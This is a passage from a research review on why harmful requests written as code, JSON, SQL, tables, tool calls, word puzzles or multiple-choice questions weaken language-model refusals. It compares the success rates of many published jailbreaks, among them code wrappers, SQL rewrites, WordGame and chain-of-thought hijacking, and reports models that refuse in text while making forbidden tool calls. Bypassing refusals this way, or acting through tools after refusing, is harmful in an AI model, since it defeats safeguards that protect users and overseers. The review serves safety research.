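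For models from 2026, the closest evidence comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which covers eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. One of its categories is "wrappers and schemas". According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt attacks, this category includes JSON, Markdown and code blocks, as well as filler text around a request. Jailbreaks in the category drew unsafe answers 32.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for plain requests. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct instructions to ignore the rules drew unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time. Only role play and similar templates had a higher rate than wrappers, at 35.7%.

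The ranking is more informative than the exact rates. The benchmark's judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless answers in a separate set labelled by people. At that error rate, even a category with no harmful answers would score 37.9% in the main test. The real error rate there must have been lower, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but nobody knows by how much. The consortium also withheld results for each model by category, so readers can't tell whether code works much better on some of the eight models than on others.

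### Without the order not to refuse

CodeMimicry accompanies its code with English instructions, and part of the wording forbids the model to refuse. Liang and colleagues tested how much this contributed by changing the instructions and running 50 requests on GPT-4o:

| What accompanied the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 90% |
| Full instructions, reworded | 72% |
| Instructions without the wording that forbids refusing | 32% |
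| A brief request to complete the code | 40% |
| Nothing | 36% |

The last three figures correspond to 16, 20 and 18 requests, which are too close to tell apart. Without the ban on refusing, the other instructions had no measurable effect beyond that of the code. Adding the ban led the model to answer 29 more of the 50 requests. Such a ban works through competing objectives and doesn't depend on code, since anyone can put one before an ordinary question.

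Liang and colleagues argue that refusal training on natural language fails to transfer to code. The 36% result for code alone gives this some support, as does their finding that, in an open Llama model, successful prompts produce activations close to those of harmless code. But the test has no plain-prose baseline for GPT-4o, which would show how much of the 36% is due to the code. It also lacks a version that combines the ban on refusing with an ordinary prose request. A result of 70% or 80% there would mean that the code hardly matters, while one near zero would mean that the ban and the code depend on each other.

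Lv and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of code and wording in their tests on the Llama 2 chat models. Putting a request into CodeChameleon's code format while leaving its wording plain rarely worked, even though the format includes instructions that discourage refusing. Scrambling the words raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the surrounding instructions were ordinary text and by 63 points when they were code.

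The models could usually recover the meaning of the scrambled requests. In 86% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the scrambling method, GPT-4 judged that the restored request had the same aim as the original. The wording matched the original exactly in at most 14% of cases.

The code was the most important part of the jailbreak by Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, which leaves the request in plain text beside the code. On three open models, removing the code structure cut the average success rate from 94% to 35%, while removing a harmless-sounding introduction cut it only to 86%.

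These results make it unlikely that code has one fixed effect on refusal. They may also help explain why CodeChameleon, which openly discourages refusal, remained so much more effective than CodeAttack, which relies on the program itself. CodeAttack's 36% on GPT-4o happens to equal the rate for CodeMimicry's code without any instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by adding the same discouragement to CodeAttack.

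### Ordinary words inside the code

Even a prompt that consists entirely of code can contain a good deal of English. Besides comments, programs often include docstrings, which are short descriptions of what a piece of code is for. Liang and colleagues applied a simple filter that deleted both before the prompt reached the model:

| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
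| GPT-4o | 36% → 8% | 94% → 34% | 90% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% → 2% | 48% → 40% | 96% → 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 0% | 80% → 58% | 98% → 26% |

The filter removed most of the successes for CodeAttack and CodeMimicry, which suggests that the harmful intent still reaches the model largely in ordinary words. The success rates don't show whether the models then refused or completed a program whose purpose was no longer clear. The latter seems more likely, since the filter removes information and doesn't make a request look more harmful. CodeChameleon's success rate fell less, especially on Llama 3.1 70B, probably because more of its request sits outside the comments. CodeMimicry also kept a success rate of at least 20%, so the remaining code must convey some of the intent.

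Wording affects whether a model refuses a request as well as whether it understands it. *Breaking the Code* (2025), a test of AI coding agents, asked for malicious programs both openly and with the plainly harmful words removed, and reports substantially more successes with the second kind of request. It also found that several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, complied with more than 70% of requests that used no jailbreak. When the request is for a program, compliance without a jailbreak can be so high that a code wrapper can add little.

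Code also makes harmful content harder for models to recognise after they have written it. Ren and colleagues asked models to assess their own answers to the stack version, first as code and then as text extracted from the code. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% of its answers as harmful in code form and 84% in text form. The rate rose from 26% to 58% for Claude 1 and from 72% to 86% for GPT-4. Code Llama's rate fell from 98% to 6%, because it flagged almost any code containing a sensitive word and often declined to assess the text.

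Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas found a similar difference for prompts when they tested three small models as safety judges on their own code-based jailbreak, with and without an instruction to first write out all the readable text in the prompt. Detection rose from 70% to 100% on Gemma 3 12B, from 50% to 91% on Ministral 8B and from 62% to 87% on Qwen3 8B. Asking for step-by-step analysis without writing out the text raised detection by only 2 to 11 points. With the full procedure, the judges wrongly flagged at most 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 3% to 12% of borderline ones, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more prompts of every kind.

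## Requests written as JSON, database queries and tables

Data records and database queries usually break a request into named fields or short conditions, whereas a comment in a program can hold a whole English sentence. In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) rewrote the same harmful requests in JSON and in the database language SQL. Two leading models of the time refused the SQL versions far less often than the JSON versions, which suggests that some departures from prose weaken refusal more than others.

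### JSON schemas and SQL queries

A JSON schema lists the fields that a data record must have and the kind of value each may hold. In the JSON version of the experiment, the model had to write data that fitted a schema based on the request. An SQL query asks a database for the rows that meet certain conditions. In a simple form, the question about bread becomes:

```
SELECT instructions FROM recipes WHERE food = 'bread';
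```

The experiment had no database behind its queries, so the model had to write the rows itself.

Yoosuf and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, do the rewriting. Each request got up to ten attempts, with a fresh rewrite each time. A separate classifier counted refusals across all the attempts. The prose versions got a single attempt:

| Model | Prose: success | JSON: success | JSON: attempts refused | SQL: success | SQL: attempts refused |
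|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 84% | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8% | 79% | 19% | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 62% | 40% | 96% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17% | 81% | 89% | 8% |

Claude gave a harmful answer to only one of the 159 prose requests. It resisted JSON requests fairly well but gave harmful answers to 89% of the SQL ones. GPT-4o showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The two Llama models answered about as many requests in JSON as in SQL, although the larger one sometimes responded to SQL with endless dashes, so limited ability may have lowered its SQL rate.

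The extra attempts can't explain the SQL result on Claude. The target models ran with randomness turned off, so repeating the same prose request would have changed little, although ten different wordings might have produced a few more successes. Yoosuf and colleagues also tried 29 older disguises from Wei and colleagues on each request, and at least one of the 29 got a harmful answer from Claude for only 34% of the requests.

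Allowing ten attempts per request makes SQL look more reliable than it was. On Claude, the successful requests needed 2.8 attempts on average. If testing stopped at the first success, the 159 requests took about 575 attempts, of which about 141 (25%) succeeded. Claude refused only 8% of attempts, so roughly two-thirds of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful enough to count as successes. The same method gives an estimated success rate per attempt of about 2% for JSON on Claude, and 44% for SQL and 12% for JSON on GPT-4o. SQL still succeeded more often than JSON on both models.

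### Did Claude learn to refuse JSON?

Yoosuf and colleagues think JSON jailbreaks worked less well on the stronger models because published jailbreak collections already included them. Developers could have trained the models to refuse those examples, but the refusals didn't carry over to SQL. This explanation is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the training data needed to check it.

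Their own tests of other formats on Claude complicate the explanation. Cypher is a query language for databases that store networks. YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers are, like JSON, ways of describing data. Sylph and Symlogix are languages that two models generated for the experiment, and each prompt that used one had to include its definition.

| Format | Success | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|
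| SQL | 89% | 8% |
| Cypher | 82% | 20% |
| Protocol Buffers | 28% | 57% |
| Symlogix | 23% | 72% |
| JSON | 17% | 81% |
| XML | 15% | 81% |
| YAML | 13% | 57% |
| Sylph | 9% | 84% |

Claude refused requests written in Sylph slightly more often than requests written in JSON, even though no refusal training could have included Sylph. Refusal training on other formats or on prose probably carried over, though Claude may instead have found the long definition of an unknown language suspicious in itself. Either way, a format's absence from safety training isn't enough to make Claude answer.

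The results in the table divide more neatly by the purpose of the format. The two established query languages succeeded on more than 80% of requests, and no other format succeeded on more than 28%. The original explanation could account for this difference if refusals learned on JSON spread to similar data formats but not to queries. It would still not explain the results for the invented languages.

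The wording may also have differed between the schemas and the queries, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote each one from scratch and nobody checked whether the plainly harmful words were kept equally often in both. A schema may need to describe the content of each field more explicitly than a query does. If so, Claude may have been reacting to the wording more than to the format.

*Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding the words constant. The researchers divided each request into the same three parts and wrote them in nine formats: seven programming languages, SQL and web addresses. The average harm score varied little between formats on GPT-4, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, but Llama 3.1 70B refused the SQL and web-address versions more often than the other seven. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because these two formats read more like ordinary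 sentences, a resemblance that others expect to make SQL dangerous.

The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, since Zou and colleagues tested neither JSON nor Claude. They also explained the format in English and presented the task as educational, and success rates on some models were so high that differences between formats would have been hard to detect. Still, SQL doesn't affect refusal the same way in every model.

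A direct test of the training explanation would train one copy of an open model to refuse harmful requests in JSON and another copy to refuse the same requests in SQL. Researchers would then test both copies on new requests, using the same words in each format. If Yoosuf and colleagues are right, each copy should refuse mainly in the format it was trained on. If both copies improve in both formats, the gap on Claude must come from something else.

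Claude resisted most harmful requests written as JSON, but the success rate rose from 17% to 94% when Yoosuf and colleagues added an encoding and a role-play story. They did not test those two additions on Claude without the JSON, so its contribution to the 94% is unknown. On Llama 3.2 90B, the two additions succeeded 36% of the time without JSON and 94% with it, so the format contributed a good deal there.

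### The same words in different formats

*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) deals with the problem of wording by matching the words of each malicious request across prose and five structured formats. A harmless fragment shows how little the formats need to differ:

```
JSON:          {"action": "bake", "object": "bread"}

YAML:          action: bake
               object: bread

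TOML:          action = "bake"
               object = "bread"

S-expression:  ((action bake) (object bread))

XML:           <action>bake</action>
               <object>bread</object>
```

Llama 3.1 8B refused requests substantially less often in JSON, YAML, TOML (a notation for program settings) and S-expressions (the nested brackets used in the programming language Lisp) than in prose, but not in XML. The words were the same, so softer wording can't explain the drop.

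The effect also appeared on Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium, but once the models stopped refusing, some complied and others gave evasive answers.

The XML result shows that a model doesn't always refuse less when a request stops looking like a sentence, since XML is at least as far from a sentence as YAML is. Refusal might instead depend on how often safety training included each format. That would explain the XML result only if XML were more common than JSON in Llama's safety data, which nobody has shown.

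The tags in XML might instead make a harmful request easier to recognise, for either of two reasons. XML names each field in both an opening and a closing tag, so a revealing word in a field name appears twice. XML also resembles web page code, where tags usually surround ordinary prose. Both explanations are guesses, but researchers could easily test them by repeating the field names in JSON, or shortening the XML tags to single letters, and checking whether the refusal rate changes.

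The study also found a direction in Llama's activations that separates these formats from prose and lowers the refusal rate when added. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that adjusting the activations of three older open models to make them better at extracting data as JSON also made them answer more harmful requests. The adjustment had no harmful purpose, so the result is relevant to developers who tune models for data processing.

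### Filling in tables and diagrams

An earlier experiment had also found XML to be unusually ineffective as a wrapper. Li, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *StructuralSleight*, put harmful requests into twelve layouts with blanks for the model to fill in. A harmless version would be a recipe table with "bread" in one cell and the ingredients and method left empty. They tried all 520 AdvBench requests once in each layout on six models. These are the attack success rates for seven of the layouts, where a "graph" is a written list of points joined by arrows:

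| Layout | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 90% | 5% | 38% | 14% | 1% | 5% |
| Python class | 87% | 28% | 23% | 18% | 2% | 29% |
| Markdown table | 69% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| LaTeX table | 68% | 3% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| JSON | 60% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| HTML table | 50% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| XML | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

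Tables were weak wrappers on every model except GPT-3.5. On the other five models, none of the three kinds of table drew harmful answers to more than 7% of requests. Li and colleagues found no successes when they sent 50 of the requests in prose, so tables may have had a small effect. But their judge model's labels matched human labels only 87.5% of the time on a deliberately difficult set, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

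Li and colleagues expected uncommon layouts to work best because models see fewer of them in training. The results for the graph layout fit that expectation on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But the Python class had the highest rate on four of the six models, even though Python is among the most familiar kinds of structured text. That is more consistent with the earlier results for code than with a general effect of rarity.

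On GPT-3.5, XML had by far the lowest rate of the twelve layouts, followed by HTML. These were the two formats built from opening and closing tags, which gives some support to the guess about tags. The other models answered too few requests in tables or data formats to test it. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Yoosuf and colleagues got almost the same result with XML as with JSON, so the exception doesn't hold for every model. The exception may also mean different things in different experiments, because Li and colleagues measured harmful answers and the word-matched study measured refusals.

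Each prompt also included an instruction to fill in the blanks as completely as possible, and Li and colleagues attribute their results to both competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They did not test the same instruction with an ordinary list of questions, which would have helped separate the two causes.

### Refusing in chat and acting through a tool

Many assistants can also use tools, such as a calendar, a database or a payment system. The developer describes each tool in a schema that the model reads with the prompt. To use one, the model writes a short structured message, and other software carries it out. A kitchen assistant might write:

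```
{"tool": "set_oven", "arguments": {"temperature": 220}}
```

In tool use, the user's request can stay in plain English while the schemas in the prompt and the model's reply are structured. Tool use therefore tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests in this format when nobody has disguised them. Unlike with a JSON wrapper alone, the model's reply can also do harm directly.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. They measured how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe call when it had tools. The rates were 52% for Qwen3 14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs.

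Command R's 10% is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool prompts also named particular tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so the explicit instruction to use a tool, rather than the format, may account for some of the unsafe calls.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these influences by adding them one at a time. They started with harmful requests in chat. Next they told the model that it was an agent and encouraged it to use tools, without supplying any, and this had little consistent effect. Then they showed it the tool schemas but told it to answer in words. Finally they told it to carry out the request with the tools. The refusal rates were:

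| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 100% | 89% | 79% |

All eight models refused less often once the tools were visible, even though the request had not changed. The exact size of this drop, from the first column to the second, is uncertain because the scoring method also changed. A judge model assessed the chat answers, while a program looked for calls to the relevant tools in the other two conditions. The drop from the second column to the third doesn't have this problem, and refusal fell by another 45 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by more than 50 for Qwen3 32B.

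These drops can't come from a failure to understand a disguised request, because the requests weren't disguised. Rodríguez and colleagues could also still detect the request's harmfulness in the models' activations. The schemas may make a request look like routine software work, or having a tool may give the model something to do other than talk. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but describing the same tools in ordinary sentences instead of schemas might.

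A model can refuse a request in writing and still attempt a forbidden tool call in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six commercial and open models simulated tools for handling sensitive records and compared their written responses with their tool calls. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%). The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. When the system prompt warned against accessing sensitive data without permission, the shares fell to between 1% and 31%.

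Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after all the tool calls. A model could look up a record and then refuse to share it because of what it contained. In most of the domains, any call to a tool for sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model did with the result. A refusal after the call may still protect the information, but it is too late if the call transferred money or deleted a file.

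Claude avoided forbidden tool calls more often than the other models, mostly because it used tools less. With a neutral system prompt, it avoided them in 80% of exchanges, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. In exchanges with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open models with plain harmful requests and found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came in the same turn as a written refusal. A model can therefore refuse and act in the same turn without a jailbreak or a long series of calls. The study also fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls among the examples. In three small trials, the models then made fewer harmful calls and kept making the harmless ones, so refusals learned in prose can sometimes carry over to structured actions. In another trial, Llama 3.2 3B also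 made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%.

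## Requests hidden in word puzzles

A harmful request written as JSON or SQL can still contain all its telling words. A word puzzle removes one or more of them and gives the model a way to work them out. ASCII art also masks words, but language models are much better at solving clues than at reading drawings. These are three puzzles for the last word of "How do I bake bread?":

```
Clue:         a five-letter food made from flour and water

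Anagram:      DABER

Word search:  M O T I K
              B R E A D
              S U N P L
```

The letters of the anagram also spell "beard", so the solver needs the rest of the sentence to choose the right word.

A word puzzle removes the plainly harmful word from the input and makes the answer begin with harmless text, because the model has to work on the puzzle first. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WordGame*, built a jailbreak that uses both effects. They point out that in preference training, neither the refusal nor the harmful answer starts by solving a puzzle, so the training gives less guidance about prompts that call for a solution first. This can explain weaker refusal but not its complete absence, since refusal training carries over to many requests and replies that were not among the examples.

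### WordGame

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions on six models, with all 520 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge model. WordGame replaces a keyword with hints. WordGame+ also includes unrelated general-knowledge questions, which the model answers first. A request counted as a success if any attempt within the limit worked:

| Model | WordGame, 5 attempts | WordGame+, 5 attempts | WordGame, 25 attempts | WordGame+, 25 attempts |
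|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude 3 | 37% | 83% | 52% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 86% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | – | – | 54% | 90% |

In the runs with 25 attempts, GPT-4 wrote the puzzles instead of GPT-3.5, so the extra attempts aren't the only difference.

Claude 3 resisted WordGame best. The attack succeeded on 37% of requests within five attempts and only 52% within 25, even with the stronger puzzle writer. If every request had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have risen to about 90%, so some requests must have failed almost every time. The unrelated questions in WordGame+ overcame most of that resistance.

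Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) got results close to the original GPT-4 figures in *Jailbreak Foundry*, which used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from the papers that introduced them. Under matched settings, WordGame succeeded on 95.7% of requests and WordGame+ on 93.0%. GPT-4 was again the judge, so it probably repeated any errors it made the first time.

Zhang and colleagues did find such errors when they looked at answers to rival jailbreaks. One of these jailbreaks replaces harmful words with the names of fruit, and the judge accepted an answer in which the model said that firearms have a peel and a stem. The researchers argue that puzzles cause less of this confusion because the model finishes solving the puzzle before it answers.

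### PUZZLED

Ahn and Lee (2026), in *PUZZLED*, hid several words of each request in a word search, an anagram or a simplified crossword. They gave five models all 520 AdvBench requests, with one attempt each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a 7 or higher counted as a success. They ran older jailbreaks on the same models for comparison. The puzzle figures are for whichever of the three puzzles worked best on each model:

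| Model | Best puzzle | CodeChameleon | ArtPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.5% | 89.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 53.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3% | 40.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.4% | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 33.1% | 32.5% |
| Average | 88.8% | 44.2% | 14.2% |

Each of the three puzzles averaged more than 75% across the five models, so choosing the best one afterwards accounts for only a small part of the result.

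The lead over other jailbreaks is less certain. The rates for CodeChameleon on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far below the 94% and 100% that Liang and colleagues found, even though Liang's group set a stricter threshold for success. CodeChameleon has several variants, and the two groups may have run different ones. The comparison also has no column for plain requests, so it doesn't show how many of these requests the models would have answered without a jailbreak.

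### Hiding the word or delaying the answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two changes by adding the parts of their jailbreak one at a time, on a sample of about 50 requests:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword hidden in a word game | 98% | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| Model also explains each hint | 100% | 74% | 80% | 46% |
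| Unrelated questions come first | 96% | 86% | 78% | 76% |

On GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4, hiding the keyword had a larger effect than the two additions that lengthen the harmless text. On Claude 3, hiding the keyword raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, and the two additions raised it by another 38. The slight drops in the last row for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 amount to one or two requests.

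The second row probably includes some of the effect of harmless text, because a model that gets only the word game still has to solve it and may write out its solution before answering. The experiment also didn't include plain requests preceded by unrelated questions, so it's impossible to tell whether harmless text would weaken refusal by itself or only in combination with a disguise.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adding an unrelated task made two older jailbreaks much more effective against Claude 3. The success rate rose from 6% to 68% for one that replaces harmful words with others, and from 0% to 46% for one that replaces the whole request with indirect clues. The small sample exaggerates these gains a little, since the original jailbreaks had succeeded 14% and 12% of the time on the full list of requests.

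Ahn and Lee ran a further test on 100 requests from another list, in which every jailbreak hid only one word. The better of two puzzles succeeded on 63% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while ASCII art and two other ways of masking a word stayed below 10%. ASCII art also removes the word from the text of the request, so the word's absence can't explain why the puzzles did so much better. The puzzles may have been easier to solve or led to a longer stretch of harmless text before the answer. The accompanying instructions also differed, which could matter as much as it did for code wrappers.

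Published transcripts show that a model can recognise the request hidden in a puzzle before it starts the harmful part of its answer, and still comply. In one from Ahn and Lee, a model found four hidden words, wrote out the restored request in full and then answered it. In one from Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3 worked out that a hidden word had to do with pirates, answered a request about software piracy, and warned that such copying is illegal. These are examples of successful jailbreaks, so they don't show how often this happens.

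### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This should help it solve puzzles, and it gives the model more opportunity to notice what the user is requesting once it has solved one. The chain of thought also puts more harmless text before the answer.

Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more often as Ahn and Lee hid more words in the puzzles, so its better puzzle-solving didn't protect it. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply, probably because the smaller model could no longer solve the puzzles. Hiding more words conceals more of the request but also lengthens the solution, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two changes.

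In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) put the same harmless puzzle before each request to Qwen3 14B, an open reasoning model. They cut off the model's reasoning about the puzzle at lengths from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, keeping the requests the same. As the reasoning grew longer, activations along the refusal direction weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones.

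They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. With longer reasoning, the model gave less weight to the harmful request relative to the puzzle. Disabling some of the components where this shift was strongest weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number chosen at random. This supports their explanation that long harmless reasoning dilutes the signal.

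The evidence from actual answers is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested another open model, s1-32B, on 100 HarmBench requests. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. However, this test didn't put a harmless puzzle before the request, and the longest condition also changed the instructions. Their complete jailbreak succeeded against GPT-5-mini on 36 of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 38 at low effort and 34 at high effort. These counts are too close to show any effect of the effort setting, which doesn't directly control the length of the reasoning.

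The complete jailbreak succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to four commercial reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It could revise its prompts after a refusal, so these rates reflect the search for a working prompt as well as the effect of harmless reasoning. Still, they show that reasoning alone did not make models of that generation safe.

The opening of a model's reasoning may matter as much as its length. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that refusal became much more predictable once the chain of thought was fixed. In models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. A chain of thought that opens with an anagram may pass the point where such a model would normally begin to refuse, though the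 study did not test puzzles. Training models to reason about safety might change that.

Leading models from 2026 resist automated jailbreaks much better than earlier ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of jailbreak. An attempt counts as a success only if at least four of five judge models agree that it succeeded. The most effective family succeeded on 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1, 8.5% to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. That family searches through many rewordings of a request, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how the models would respond to a word puzzle.

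### What the answers are worth

A model that answers through a jailbreak may answer badly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then designed a score that takes quality into account. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

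score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer that doesn't refuse and is rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both.

Souly and colleagues found that this score differed from human ratings of 1,361 answers by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.26 for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 0.58 for a keyword judge. The earlier judge also rated answers as too harmful by an average of 0.21, which is a reason for caution about success rates based on GPT-4's ratings. Nguyen and colleagues used a judge model that also followed the StrongREJECT instructions. Across all eight jailbreaks they compared, it gave an average success rate of 26.8%, compared with 68.3% for the keyword judge.

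For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is dangerous.

Researchers tested whether jailbreaks reduce a model's ability by applying 37 of them where refusal wasn't an issue. They sent disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and disguised exam questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

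These tests show a loss of quality, but for harmful requests they still rely on a judge's opinion of the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers instead. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology, through instructions or fine-tuning, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. They defined the loss as a share of the model's original accuracy:

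jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Refusals don't count towards the accuracy through the jailbreak, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the model gives.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewording the request, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, leaving about 8% of the answers correct. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak worked was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with maths problems reworded to sound harmful, and its accuracy fell by at most 26%.

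PAIR was also among the most effective jailbreaks according to StrongREJECT, so the two measures can differ sharply, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. PAIR may also have changed some of the maths problems while rewording them, so that the model gave a good answer to a different question. The same could happen when a model misreads a word puzzle.

Neither study included word puzzles. The closest evidence comes from ciphers, which a model also has to decode before it can answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. In a sample of transcripts, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79).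 Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning and with jailbreaks that added more text.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Most of their jailbreaks required little decoding, which may be why the larger models had no advantage. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so the losses they measured are closer to what a determined user would face.

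Word puzzles leave most of a request in ordinary text, so a capable model that solves one should lose less accuracy than it would with a full cipher. Zhang and colleagues noticed one limitation of their own jailbreak, which is that models gave instructions for carrying out a request but did not carry it out, even where another jailbreak could get them to do so. To take a harmless example, a model asked for a speech would give advice on how to write one.

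## Multiple-choice questions that suppress refusal without any disguise

A word puzzle hides part of a request. A multiple-choice question can leave the whole request in plain English and add only some possible answers and an instruction to pick one:

```
Open-ended:       What gas makes bread dough rise?

Multiple choice:  What gas makes bread dough rise?
                  A) oxygen
                  B) carbon dioxide
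                  C) helium
                  D) nitrogen
                  Give only the letter.
```

Multiple-choice questions, which state the request openly, are the cleanest test of whether format alone can weaken refusal. If a model refuses a hazardous question in open-ended form but answers it as multiple choice, a hidden or misread word can't explain the difference.

### The same questions with and without options

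Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues ran this test in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 expert-written multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made open-ended versions by removing the answer options, and reworded 830 questions to work without them.

They asked Llama 3.1 8B each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times, then searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they told the model to answer with only a letter and checked its most likely first token. Anything other than A, B, C or D counted as a refusal.

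Many of the questions don't provoke a refusal in any format. Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended attempts and Qwen about 1%. The informative questions are those that Llama refused in at least six of its ten open-ended attempts. When these were presented as multiple choice, Llama refused almost none of them and picked the correct answer about as often as it did for questions it had never refused. Llama therefore had the knowledge it had refused to share. A single letter gives the user less information than a written explanation, but it still identifies which of the four options is true.

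### The tuned lens

To find where in the model the refusal disappeared, Epifantsev and colleagues used the logit lens, a tool that shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each updates the activations it receives from the one before. After the last layer, a final step converts the activations into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to the activations at an earlier layer.

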